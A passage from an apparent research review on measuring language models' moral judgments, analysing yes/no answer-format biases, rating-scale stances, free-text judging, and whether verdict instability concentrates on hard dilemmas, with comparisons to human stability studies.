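The last model would seem strongly in favor if an evaluator asked only whether it approves, and fairly opposed if the evaluator asked only whether it opposes. Its average rate over both questions is 60%, the same as for the invented models A and B. The coin and the model that always says "no" both average 50% and differ only in b.

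### Word and position

If every question ends with "Answer ONLY with yes or no", the word "yes" is always the first option, so b combines a pull toward the word with a pull toward the position. Huang therefore asked each question with "no" printed first as well. When "yes" comes first, the two pulls act together, and when "no" comes first, they oppose each other:

b (yes first) = word + position

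b (no first) = word − position.

The word term is half the sum of the two values of b, and the position term is half their difference. If b is 0.6 with "yes" first and 0.2 with "no" first, the word term is 0.4 and the position term is 0.2. Each dilemma had 12 versions of the approve-or-oppose question, and within each version only the verb changed.

With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, the largest in the study. This means that it said "yes" about 5% of the time, whereas a consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions, or 50% of the time. The bias is the sum of a word term of −0.70, toward "no", and a position term of −0.21, toward the option printed last. With "no" first, the two terms imply a bias of −0.48, so reversing the order alone would have roughly halved the apparent bias.

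Only 43% of Sonnet 4.5's planned sets of matched answers were complete, because many answers were not in the required format. These estimates could be off if the model broke the format more often on certain dilemmas, but missing answers alone are unlikely to explain a bias this large.

### Neutral labels and the affirmative verdict

The word term could still arise because a model favors the word "no" or because it favors rejecting any proposition, however the answer is worded. To separate these, Huang asked for a letter instead, with instructions such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. The design independently varies the verb, the meaning of the letters and the order of the options, which gives eight combinations.

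Each answer scores +1 if it means yes and −1 if it means no. Four averages then separate the influences:

- The average over all eight combinations is verdict attachment, a pull toward the affirmative answer itself.
- Half the difference between the averages for "approve" and "oppose" is the stance.
- Half the difference between the averages when A means yes and when B means yes is the pull toward A.
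- Half the difference between the averages when the yes option comes first and when it comes last is the pull toward the first position.

A model that always chose A would score 1 on the pull toward A and 0 on the other three pulls. A model that answered yes to every question would score 1 on verdict attachment and 0 on the other three.

| Model and reasoning setting | Apparent bias | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment |
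|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

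Sonnet 4.5's double "no" was therefore not a sincere refusal to take sides. With letters, digits, and plus and minus signs as labels, its verdict attachment was between −0.13 and +0.07, far smaller than its word term of −0.70. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", it leaned toward "I do not" by 0.60, whichever meaning each was given. Missing answers limited the "I do" test to 9 dilemmas and the letter test to 11.

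GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite result. With reasoning off, its apparent bias in the yes-or-no format was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, so it would have passed a test that only reversed the question. When it answered with letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. Luna gave the answer that meant yes 71% of the time, whereas a consistent respondent would do so half the time. The attachment appeared with all five sets of labels and at all three reasoning settings.

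Huang argues that Luna's attachment was also present in the yes-or-no questions, where balancing the surface features cannot expose it. The definitions make this doubtful, because an answer of "yes" also affirms, so an attachment to the affirmative verdict would add to the word term. Luna's word term was −0.03, so a pull of about 0.45 away from the word "yes" would have to cancel the attachment. But with the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Luna's pull toward either word was only 0.02, while its attachment was +0.36. So the attachment may arise only when a model has to translate its verdict into a label.

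An experiment in the paper's supplement shows that the attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with full questions about each of the two courses of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done. Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with digits, and neither of the lower values was distinguishable from zero. Its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. The size of each bias therefore depends on both the model and the set of questions, as the wording component of variance did in earlier experiments.

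In the same experiment, the "no" bias persisted in newer models than those Cheung and colleagues tested. With their full-question pairs, Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to both questions 58 percentage points more often than "yes" to both. The difference was 86 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 33 for Luna. Luna's figure is the least reliable, because its result on an unchanged control pair moved by 17 points between the two rounds of data collection.

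### How widespread the biases are

All 23 configurations had at least one bias whose 95% interval excluded zero, but testing 12 biases in each made a chance finding more likely. Of the 276 estimates, 139 excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected if no biases existed. After Huang corrected for multiple tests and ignored biases smaller than 0.05, 20 configurations still had at least one. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

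No single correction would suit all of these models. In the yes-or-no format, both Gemini models favored the option printed first, while every sizable position bias in a Claude model favored the last. The direction could also reverse within one model when the labels changed, so subtracting an order bias measured with the letters A and B could make that model's yes-or-no results worse. Newer models were not consistently less biased. Opus 5 with thinking off favored "no", the last option and the letter B.

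### Measuring stance on a scale

Testing these biases requires an estimate of stance that does not come from the same yes-or-no answers. Huang had the models rate each course of action separately, for example from 0 for "totally unacceptable" to 10 for "totally acceptable". The stance, θ, is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus the average rating of the other, with ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, so a stance of zero is a tie. If a model rates helping the mother at 7 out of 10 and refusing at 4, its stance is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

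A model might favor high numbers, or numbers near the start of a rating scale. The ratings therefore covered 24 conditions, which combined two scales, three wordings, both directions of the scale and both courses. If a model always favored high numbers, both courses would seem more acceptable when 10 meant acceptable and less acceptable when 10 meant unacceptable, so the bias would cancel out of the difference between their ratings.

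Stance estimates from different forms of the scale had a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 after correction for sampling noise, on an axis from −1 to 1. This is much smaller than the largest yes-or-no bias, so when the scale and the yes-or-no format disagree, the yes-or-no format is more likely to be wrong. But the spread is still large enough to matter near a tie, where a model with an estimated stance of 0.05 could easily lean slightly the other way.

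The scale also shows that some differences between models are not caused by the format. On a dilemma labeled "Rwanda", Gemini 3 Flash favored the rule-breaking course with a stance of +0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67. It rated that course acceptable whether high or low numbers meant acceptable, and it chose the same course when it answered in its own words. Its written reasons gave more weight to consequences than the other models' did. Someone who saw only a single yes-or-no answer might have dismissed the difference as a formatting error.

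### What reasoning changes

Reasoning greatly reduced some of the largest biases. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42. Opus 5's apparent bias shrank from −0.32 to −0.04 at its maximum setting.

In other models, reasoning reduced some effects but not others. Sonnet 4.6's position term shrank from −0.13 to −0.02 at maximum effort, but its word term stayed at about −0.15. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no apparent bias without reasoning, but +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three settings, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. An evaluator who looked only at apparent bias would have missed reasoning's effect on Luna.

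A model may not reason even when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls, Sonnet 4.6 in 96.5% and Luna in 60.5%. For the two Claude models, comparing "off" with "low" therefore mostly compares two sets of direct answers. A study of reasoning needs to report how many reasoning tokens the models used.

### Why a fixed pull shows on hard cases

A survey made up mostly of clear cases can make a biased model look unbiased. If the stance is far from the tie, a modest pull toward "yes" will not change the verdict. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

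p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)).

The offset m is the strength of the pull, in the same units as stance. It raises the probability of the rule-breaking course when the response feature points toward that course, and lowers it when the feature points away. The transition width s sets how gradually the verdict switches as the stance crosses the tie. Huang calls s decisiveness, but it differs from the decisiveness score of Libert and colleagues.

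Suppose that m is 0.1 and s is 0.2 in every case.

| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Bias b | Average within-form entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The pull is the same in every row, but the bias falls from 0.24 at the tie to 0.02 at a stance of 0.8, and within-form entropy also falls. At the tie, the bias equals tanh(m/2s), so it depends only on the strength of the pull, m, relative to the transition width, s.

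A mechanical pull toward a word would make a model's verdicts change with the question form mainly on hard cases, provided that the model's stance is closer to zero on those cases than on clear ones. That pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the model is uncertain because the moral question is difficult. A model with such a pull would pass the earlier test of whether divided verdicts follow independently judged difficulty, but it would fail the test of whether the verdict rate stays stable under morally irrelevant changes, so a researcher needs both tests.

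Being close to a tie does not create a bias. On the scale, all 18 dilemmas were near the tie for Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, and 17 of them were near it for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Yet Sonnet 4.5 had a word term of −0.70, while GPT-5.4 mini had almost none. An existing bias can affect the verdict when a dilemma is near the tie, but a model without that bias can answer such dilemmas consistently.

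The curve also shows that averaging the two question forms makes a stance look weaker than it is, although the average stays on the correct side of 50%. With a stance of 0.2, a width of 0.2 and no pull, a model would choose the rule-breaking course 73% of the time. With a pull (m) of 0.4, it would choose that course 95% of the time in one form and 27% in the other, an average of 61%. A balanced verdict rate of 60% can therefore reflect a fairly clear leaning combined with a strong format bias.

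### When a small bias is uninformative

Huang fitted m and s to each configuration and found three explanations for an apparent bias near zero. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had an estimated word offset m of −0.03. Almost all its dilemmas were close to a tie, so a strong pull toward one answer word would probably have shown. But the 95% interval for m runs from −0.12 to +0.09, and an offset of 0.1 can shift close verdicts noticeably. The model also had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters, so its robustness, if real, does not extend to other formats.

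Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its tie. Its fit suggests a pull toward "no" and a weaker pull toward the first position, but both were mostly hidden because its stance was far from zero on the other 15 dilemmas. Opus 5 at maximum effort had a transition width of only 0.03, so its verdict switched almost completely within a narrow band around the tie. Few dilemmas fell inside that band, so there was little evidence of how strong any pull was.

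If m and s describe the model rather than the set of dilemmas, they should predict its biases on new cases. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas and fixed the predictions before decoding any of the yes-or-no answers.

| Term | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The averages were close, but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor. They correlated with the observed biases at 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position, so errors on separate dilemmas partly canceled in the average. For position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas, −0.33, would have been more accurate. All ten new dilemmas were near the point where the model is tied between the options, so the test could not show whether the bias disappears on clear cases, the curve's most important prediction.

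### Transition width and temperature

The width s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every configuration ran at a temperature of 1, so different temperature settings don't explain the range. A wide transition can still look like random sampling, and the formula resembles the one for temperature. At a stance of 0.1 and with no pull, a model with a width of 0.03 would choose the favored course in 97% of runs, and one with a width of 0.95 would choose it in 53%.

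Transition width describes how a model's stance becomes a score gap between tokens, and temperature determines how that gap becomes probabilities. Huang found transition widths of 0.27 and 0.30 in Qwen and Nemotron, whose sampled verdicts implied effective temperatures close to the setting of 1. When the models reasoned before answering, the widths fell to 0.15 and 0.13, although the temperature setting stayed the same.

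The two are separate causes, but both affect the verdict rate. If s is the width at a temperature of 1, then a one-token answer at temperature T has an effective width of s × T. In the earlier example, with m at 0.1 and s at 0.2, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the bias at the tie from 0.24 to 0.85. At a stance of 0.4, the same change lowers it from 0.11 to almost zero. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier verdicts therefore makes the answer format affect the closest cases more.

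### Answers in free text

The most direct way to avoid these pulls is to have models answer in their own words, without a yes, a no or a letter. Huang did this in another part of the experiment, asking the models what they would do. A second model then read each answer and recorded the course of action chosen, or that there was no clear commitment. Its job was not to judge the dilemma itself.

Two judge models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, read 23,035 answers from 21 configurations. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of them. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer committed to a course at all, never about which course it chose. Changing the order of the judge's options (2,257 comparisons) or the judge's labels (1,123 comparisons) never reversed a recorded choice.

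Huang also read 120 difficult answers without seeing the judges' classifications, and agreed with the judges almost every time on which course an answer chose. Agreement on whether an answer made a clear choice at all was lower, at 87.9% with the Claude judge and 78.3% with the GPT judge. This second distinction matters most for moral uncertainty, because an answer that expresses real doubt may be classified either way.

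The high rate of commitment is not evidence of confidence, because one of the prompts said "You must decide" and asked for a single course of action. An uncertain model that followed those instructions would still commit. Free text also doesn't remove sampling noise, since two runs can give opposite decisions even when the judges transcribe both perfectly.

Across dilemmas, the free-text choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with the scale ratings, and correlated equally well with the balanced yes-or-no answers. This is good evidence that all three methods measure a shared stance, but it does not show that the two options tie at the same point under each method. If free text favored the rule-breaking course slightly more on every dilemma, the correlation would stay high, but verdicts on the closest cases would reverse.

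The three methods also use the same story text, so any bias from its wording, or from the order in which it introduces the two courses of action, would affect all three. The dilemmas are well known, so models may have seen them in training. The findings therefore concern sensitivity to the answer format in familiar stories, not sensitivity to paraphrases of those stories.

Hosted models can also change after a study ends. Over seven weeks, Huang repeated a set of matched questions on Sonnet 4.6 under the same model name, with thinking off. The contrast between opposite questions stayed at −0.273, while a measure of order bias shrank from −0.176 to −0.091. The order result comes from 11 groups of questions, although two larger comparisons showed similar declines. The cause is unknown. A correction for order bias estimated in June would have been about twice as large as the one needed in August.

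## Whether instability concentrates on hard cases

If changing verdicts reflected moral uncertainty, a model would change its verdict more often on hard cases than on clear ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that instability concentrates in morally ambiguous cases, based on 2,939 conflicts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. But nobody rated how hard those cases were. The study infers ambiguity from the models' own verdicts, so it can show that models are unstable on cases that divide them, but not that those cases are morally hard.

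### Eleven edits to each conflict

In each post, the narrator describes a conflict and asks whether they were at fault. The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is not enough information. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Six added a persuasive remark, such as a claim that friends thought the narrator had overreacted. The other two retold the story without the forum's vocabulary, one in the first person and one in the third.

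Four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions at a temperature of 0.4. The table compares their flip rates with how often three runs on the original text disagreed.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasive remarks | Retellings | Three runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
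| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Average | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

On average, the flip rate under surface edits stays within the noise floor, but GPT-4.1's rate is almost twice its own floor. Two runs of GPT-4.1 on the same text disagree on about 2.6% of cases (two-thirds of the three-run figure), so sampling noise explains at most about a third of its flips under surface edits. For DeepSeek, the same conversion gives about 8.9%, enough to explain all of its flips.

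Some of the edits may have changed the case. Two reviewers checked 100 altered texts, and both found the core conflict intact every time. One reviewer saw unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and they agreed on 75. These figures imply that they flagged only one text in common, so either reviewer alone would have missed many of the changes the other noticed.

The persuasive remarks are not meant to be morally irrelevant. A narrator who admits to having behaved this way before, for example, gives a reason to judge the conduct more harshly. Other remarks add only an opinion. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the edit replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models switched to blaming him. Across all posts, this kind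 of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

The retellings had the largest effect, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to narrative perspective. But the original posts are already in the first person, and the first-person retelling still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person one. Most of the effect must therefore come from something the two retellings share. Both removed the forum's language and came with new instructions and answer labels that no longer mentioned the forum. A model that had learned how the forum's members usually vote might judge differently without those cues, even if the narrator's perspective made no difference.

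### Verdicts that blame everyone or no one

Flip rates depended strongly on the original verdict. The rate was 54.0% when the model had blamed no one, 50.6% when it had blamed everyone, 29.8% when it had blamed the narrator and 8.9% when it had blamed the other party. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign that the less common verdicts mark genuinely ambiguous cases.

The sizes of these rates are doubtful, though the order of the categories may still be right. The original verdicts blamed the other party 55.6% of the time, so if the remaining verdicts flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%. But the paper reports 12.4% for all edits combined. It also gives two different rates for verdicts that blame no one, 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another.

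Even so, a case can be easy when the verdict blames no one. Two people who misread a text message, for example, may both be plainly innocent. A model can also change its verdict without changing whether it blames the narrator, as when it moves from blaming everyone to blaming only the narrator. Of all the flips, 42% were of this kind. Human raters who sorted models' free-form answers into the five verdicts also disagreed mostly about similar categories, such as whether an answer blamed the narrator alone or both sides.

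Chance also makes uncommon verdicts look unstable. If a model usually blames the other party but happens to blame no one in two of its three original runs, the reference verdict will be "no one". The next run will probably produce the usual verdict and count as a flip.

### Flips that resampling would produce

The main evidence that uncertainty predicts instability comes from 200 of the posts, which each model judged 15 times without any edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the first run as the reference verdict, calculated the entropy of the other 14, and normalized it by dividing by log₂ 5, the maximum for five verdicts. Verdicts on posts with higher entropy flipped more often after an edit. The body of the paper gives correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, while the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. Using the same runs for the entropy and the reference verdict would inflate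 the correlation, so the abstract's figures may come from an analysis that did not hold one run back.

Some correlation would appear even if the edits did nothing, because a model split between two verdicts will often switch between runs on the same text. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much of the effect this could explain. It assumes that the edit does nothing, that the runs are independent, and that the model uses only two of the five verdicts. If p is the probability of one of those two verdicts, the chance of a flip is 2p(1 − p), the same as the chance that two runs on the unedited text disagree.

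| | Nearly settled case | Divided case |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized entropy | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Entropy in bits | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Split with that entropy | 98.4/1.6 | 65.5/34.5 |
| Flips expected by chance | 3% | 45% |
| Flip rate fitted in the study | 15–25% | 35–55% |

In the divided cases, chance alone would produce a flip rate in the middle of the study's reported range. In the nearly settled cases, the reported rate is five to eight times what chance would produce. Flips that resampling alone can't explain are therefore easiest to see in cases where the model looked settled.

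Assuming a two-way split affects the result for divided cases, because such a split produces the most disagreement for a given entropy in this range. If the model instead spread its minority answers evenly over the other four verdicts, chance would produce 28% disagreement at an entropy of 0.4, so the edits could explain more of the disagreement observed. At an entropy of 0.05, chance would produce about 2%, so the gap there would remain.

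Fourteen runs are also too few to measure low entropy well. One dissenting run in 14 gives a normalized entropy of 0.16, so no single case can score 0.05, and the fitted rate at 0.05 is an interpolation between unanimous cases and cases with one dissent. A model with a 10% chance of dissenting on a case would still be unanimous in 14 runs about 23% of the time, and its verdict would flip on 18% of edited versions by chance. But such cases cannot be common enough to explain the gap, because even DeepSeek, the least consistent model, gives different verdicts in only about 9% of pairs of runs when its divided cases are included.

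The fitted rates may be too high, since they exceed the overall average of 12.4% even for nearly settled cases. The full set of posts supports the same conclusion without the fit. Averaged over the 11 edits, GPT-4.1's flip rate was about 11.7%, compared with roughly 2.6% between two runs on unchanged text. DeepSeek's flip rate under the edits was about 12.9%, although its average normalized entropy was 0.157 and GPT-4.1's was 0.043. If a model's self-consistency determined how well its verdicts withstood edits, GPT-4.1 should have flipped much less often than DeepSeek.

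The edits may still have affected the divided cases, where counting flips can miss even a large effect. Running each edited version many times would show whether they did.

Some of the extra flips may also have been reasonable responses to a new claim about someone's conduct. Six of the 11 edits were persuasive remarks, and they account for almost half of all flips. A fairer test of instability would plot entropy against flips from the surface edits alone, after subtracting the chance rate for each case.

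### Instructions and reasoning

Changing the instructions had a larger effect than most changes to the text. On 100 unaltered posts, asking the model to give its explanation first and then its verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message in which an operator sets a model's task, changed 22.5%. Dropping the instructions and letting the model answer freely changed 55.0%.

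These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The sample contained equal numbers of GPT-4.1's verdicts from four blame categories, so only a quarter of its posts had GPT-4.1's most stable verdict. That verdict made up over half of all the models' original verdicts, so the noise floor for this sample would probably be higher than 8.3%. The result for free answers also depends on GPT-4.1 mini, which sorted them into the five verdicts. On a set of 59 answers, it matched two human raters 48% and 56% of the time, while the raters matched each other 68% of the time, so misclassification probably accounts for some of the 55.0%.

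Free answers showed a form of caution that the fixed verdicts hid. The models gave no verdict in 21.0% of free answers, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A model that gives a divided verdict when told to choose might have declined to judge if it had been answering freely.

Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were also sensitive to the instructions, with flip rates between 17.2% and 22.9%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the written reasoning of three of them for signs that the model had rechecked its conclusion. Verdicts agreed across instructions 37.9% of the time when the model rechecked under all three sets of instructions, and 76.2% of the time when it never rechecked. This suggests that something about the case prompts both rechecking and instability.

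The models also tended to recheck the same cases. When one did, others did too 85.2% of the time, although only 45.8% of reasoning texts overall included rechecking. If the 85.2% counts cases in which at least one of the other two models rechecked, the expected figure would be about 71% even if the models rechecked independently, so the evidence for shared difficulty is weaker than the gap between 85.2% and 45.8% suggests. The models could also share a weakness that makes them all recheck a question most people find easy.

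### Why model behavior cannot define difficulty

If the models' verdicts determine which cases count as hard, the hypothesis that instability concentrates on hard cases becomes true by definition. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* avoids this problem by calling its two groups of scenarios "model-consensus" and "model-disputed" rather than easy and hard, because only the models' behavior separates them. The disputed group includes many cases that philosophers contest, such as torture to find a ticking bomb and the use of autonomous weapons. This offers some reassurance that the disputed cases are hard, but the comparison came after the models had sorted them.

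*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) explains that when a model stands in for a panel of experts, the entropy of its predicted distribution is the sum of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from disagreement among the experts about an item, and more labeling would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited information about the experts' views.

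A model might give X a probability of one half in a moral case because it has learned that thoughtful people split evenly, or because it predicts that they all agree but can't predict on which option. Both produce 1 bit of entropy, but only the first reflects disagreement about the case. The paper separates the two using labels that people have already supplied. In a test on human disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another, its epistemic measure identified items worth sending to people better than total entropy did, but no better than a simpler rule based on counts.

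### Independent measures of difficulty

Annotators can supply the missing label, as they did for MoralChoice's clear cases, but a small panel's label is unreliable. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 on what would benefit the person described, but only 0.32 and 0.36 on two questions about which action was preferable. A majority vote settled the disagreements.

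That vote hides how contested a case is. If 60% of people prefer one action, a random panel of three will have a majority for the other action 35% of the time. The panel will be unanimous 28% of the time, which could make the case look clear. Recording the split from a larger panel would preserve the information that the vote discards.

Large numbers of public votes solve the problem of size, but people can disagree without being uncertain. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured disagreement and uncertainty separately for 135 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, using 54,827 judgments. A language model classified each comment as certain or uncertain. When fewer than about 30% of people took the minority side, the majority was usually more certain. Near an even split, either side could be more certain. An evenly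 split vote therefore doesn't show whether one side is more certain than the other.

In an experiment with 2,159 people, Chen and colleagues also showed some participants how the forum had voted. Afterward, 15.9% of judgments changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Among judgments not already at maximum confidence, 25.9% became more confident, compared with 8.6% in the control group. Seeing the vote could therefore strengthen a judgment as well as weaken it, depending partly on how many others agreed with the participant.

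A third approach is to prove that the duties in a case conflict. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues extracted 185 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a model to translate each into logical statements: a premise P describing the situation, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A program called a solver then checked three conditions:

- P and D₁ can both be true.
- P and D₂ can both be true.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true.

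Of the 185 cases, 156 met all three conditions, which means there was no way to satisfy both duties. This rules out dilemmas with an easy compromise that a panel might overlook, but it doesn't show which duty is stronger. A promise to meet a friend for coffee and a duty to help an injured child would pass the test if it were impossible to do both, yet almost nobody would find the choice hard. The proof also depends on how accurately the story was translated into logical statements, because the solver checks only those statements.

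Libert and colleagues added facts that settle a dilemma, which lets researchers compare a hard and a clear version of the same story. This controls for subject matter and much of the wording, which differ between MoralChoice's hard and clear sets. Someone still has to judge whether the new facts settle the question, so the method works best with a panel of readers. If the readers split over the original and agree on the altered version, a model's verdicts should do the same.

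### Comparing a model's spread with people's

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum and had a model rewrite them to remove signs of their origin. They then asked each of ten models about every dilemma as many times as people had voted on it, at a temperature of 1. For each dilemma, they compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from each model with the share from people.

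The models matched people well on dilemmas where at least 90% of voters agreed. On the most contested dilemmas, the average difference was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for a panel that combined several models' verdicts. If people split 50/50 and the difference is the same in every case, 0.34 corresponds to a model that splits 84/16. Even the best models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable", where people were split.

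Sampling noise contributes to that difference. The dilemmas averaged 32 votes each, and two evenly split groups of that size would differ by about 0.10 by chance. The remaining gap is clear evidence that these models did not reproduce human disagreement.

A worse match with human verdicts on contested cases does not show whether the models' own verdicts varied more on those cases than on clear ones. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would differ from people by 0.05 on a 95/5 case and by 0.45 on a 55/45 case, even though its verdicts never varied on either. Correlating the entropy of each model's repeated answers with the human split would test this directly, and the repeated answers that Russo and colleagues collected are suitable for this.

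Disagreement between models seems to follow human disagreement in at least one other task. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models that classified texts disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided human coders. But models can disagree with each other even if each gives the same answer on every run, so this is only weak evidence about how much one model's answers vary between runs.

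Judgments of argument quality offer a closer test. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had two Gemma-4 models choose the better argument in each of 15,000 pairs, presented in both orders. Crowd ratings independently measured how close the two arguments were in quality.

| Model | Reversals when people had little preference | Reversals when people had a strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Small Gemma-4 | 35.1% | 22.7% |
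| Large Gemma-4 | 16.6% | 2.6% |

Both models reversed their choices more often on close pairs, by 12.4 points for the small model and 14.0 for the large one. The small model also reversed more than a fifth of its choices where people had a strong preference, so difficulty does not explain most of its instability. A moral survey could produce the same pattern, and a researcher who reported only that hard cases were less stable would miss most of the instability.

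### How often people change their own answers

People also waver more on hard moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. The second of their two studies had 82 participants and repeated six choices twice per session. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more common choice.

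Stability averaged between 99.0% and 99.6% on three choices where almost everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% on three controversial ones. Participants were also less stable on choices they reported finding more difficult, so instability was linked to their own sense of difficulty as well as to disagreement with others.

Dickerson and colleagues compared models with a crowd but had no benchmark for individuals, which these results provide. On the most evenly divided choice, 52.9% of answers favored one patient, so two random answers from the whole group would disagree about half the time. Stability on that choice was 86.4%, so two answers from the same person disagreed at most about 24% of the time. A model that reproduced the crowd's split of answers would therefore give conflicting answers about twice as often as a typical person in the crowd.

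However, the fact that people change their answers doesn't show that they are right to do so. The order of the patients and their features changed between repetitions, so some of the instability may be a response to presentation, and the rest could include lapses of attention. The study does show that an agent can be nearly constant on clear cases and moderately unstable on hard ones. A model with the same pattern might only be imitating human answers, and the fixed-credence argument would apply to both the model and the participants.

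### Holding the ethical theory fixed

A model's verdicts on a hard case may vary because different ethical theories recommend different actions. If so, having the model keep to one theory should remove much of the variation. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with four scenarios and three theories. Deontology judges actions by rules and duties, utilitarianism by their outcomes, and virtue ethics by the character they express. In one scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child can either tell her the truth or say that he is at the grocery store.

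For each scenario and theory, the researchers wrote three prompts that hinted at the theory without naming it. Three small models answered all 36 prompts. Gemini and human annotators turned the answers into logical statements, and the researchers then checked each pair of answers under the same theory for conflicts.

| Theory | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
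| Deontology | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

The paper's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted. If the theory really was fixed, doubt about which theory is correct cannot explain these conflicts.

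The prompts did not fully fix which moral theory the model applied. In one answer to a deontological prompt, Llama based the choice on motivations and consequences, which a strict deontologist would not do. The three prompts also supplied different reasons. According to one, lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth, while according to another, telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect her. Deontology contains both duties and does not always determine which is stronger, so a model could apply the theory and still be uncertain. Such uncertainty would be reasonable in the scenario with the highest conflict rate.

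Nokhiz and colleagues also count some compatible answers as conflicts. In their worked example, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against protection from harm in the other. Both answers could be true, but the researchers count the pair as inconsistent because the two statements do not fully align. They also did not run any identical prompt more than once, so they have no measure of how much answers vary from sampling alone.

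A stronger version would name the theory, tell the model to apply it, and use cases where the theory allows only one answer. One of the four scenarios nearly meets that last condition. In it, a hospital director can fund either pain relief for ten dying children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adult lives every year. A utilitarian has little reason to hesitate to choose the clinic, yet 2 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted under utilitarianism. If repeated runs and simple verdicts confirmed that result, neither doubt between theories nor a close balance of reasons would plausibly explain it.

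## Stated uncertainty, abstention and training for consistency

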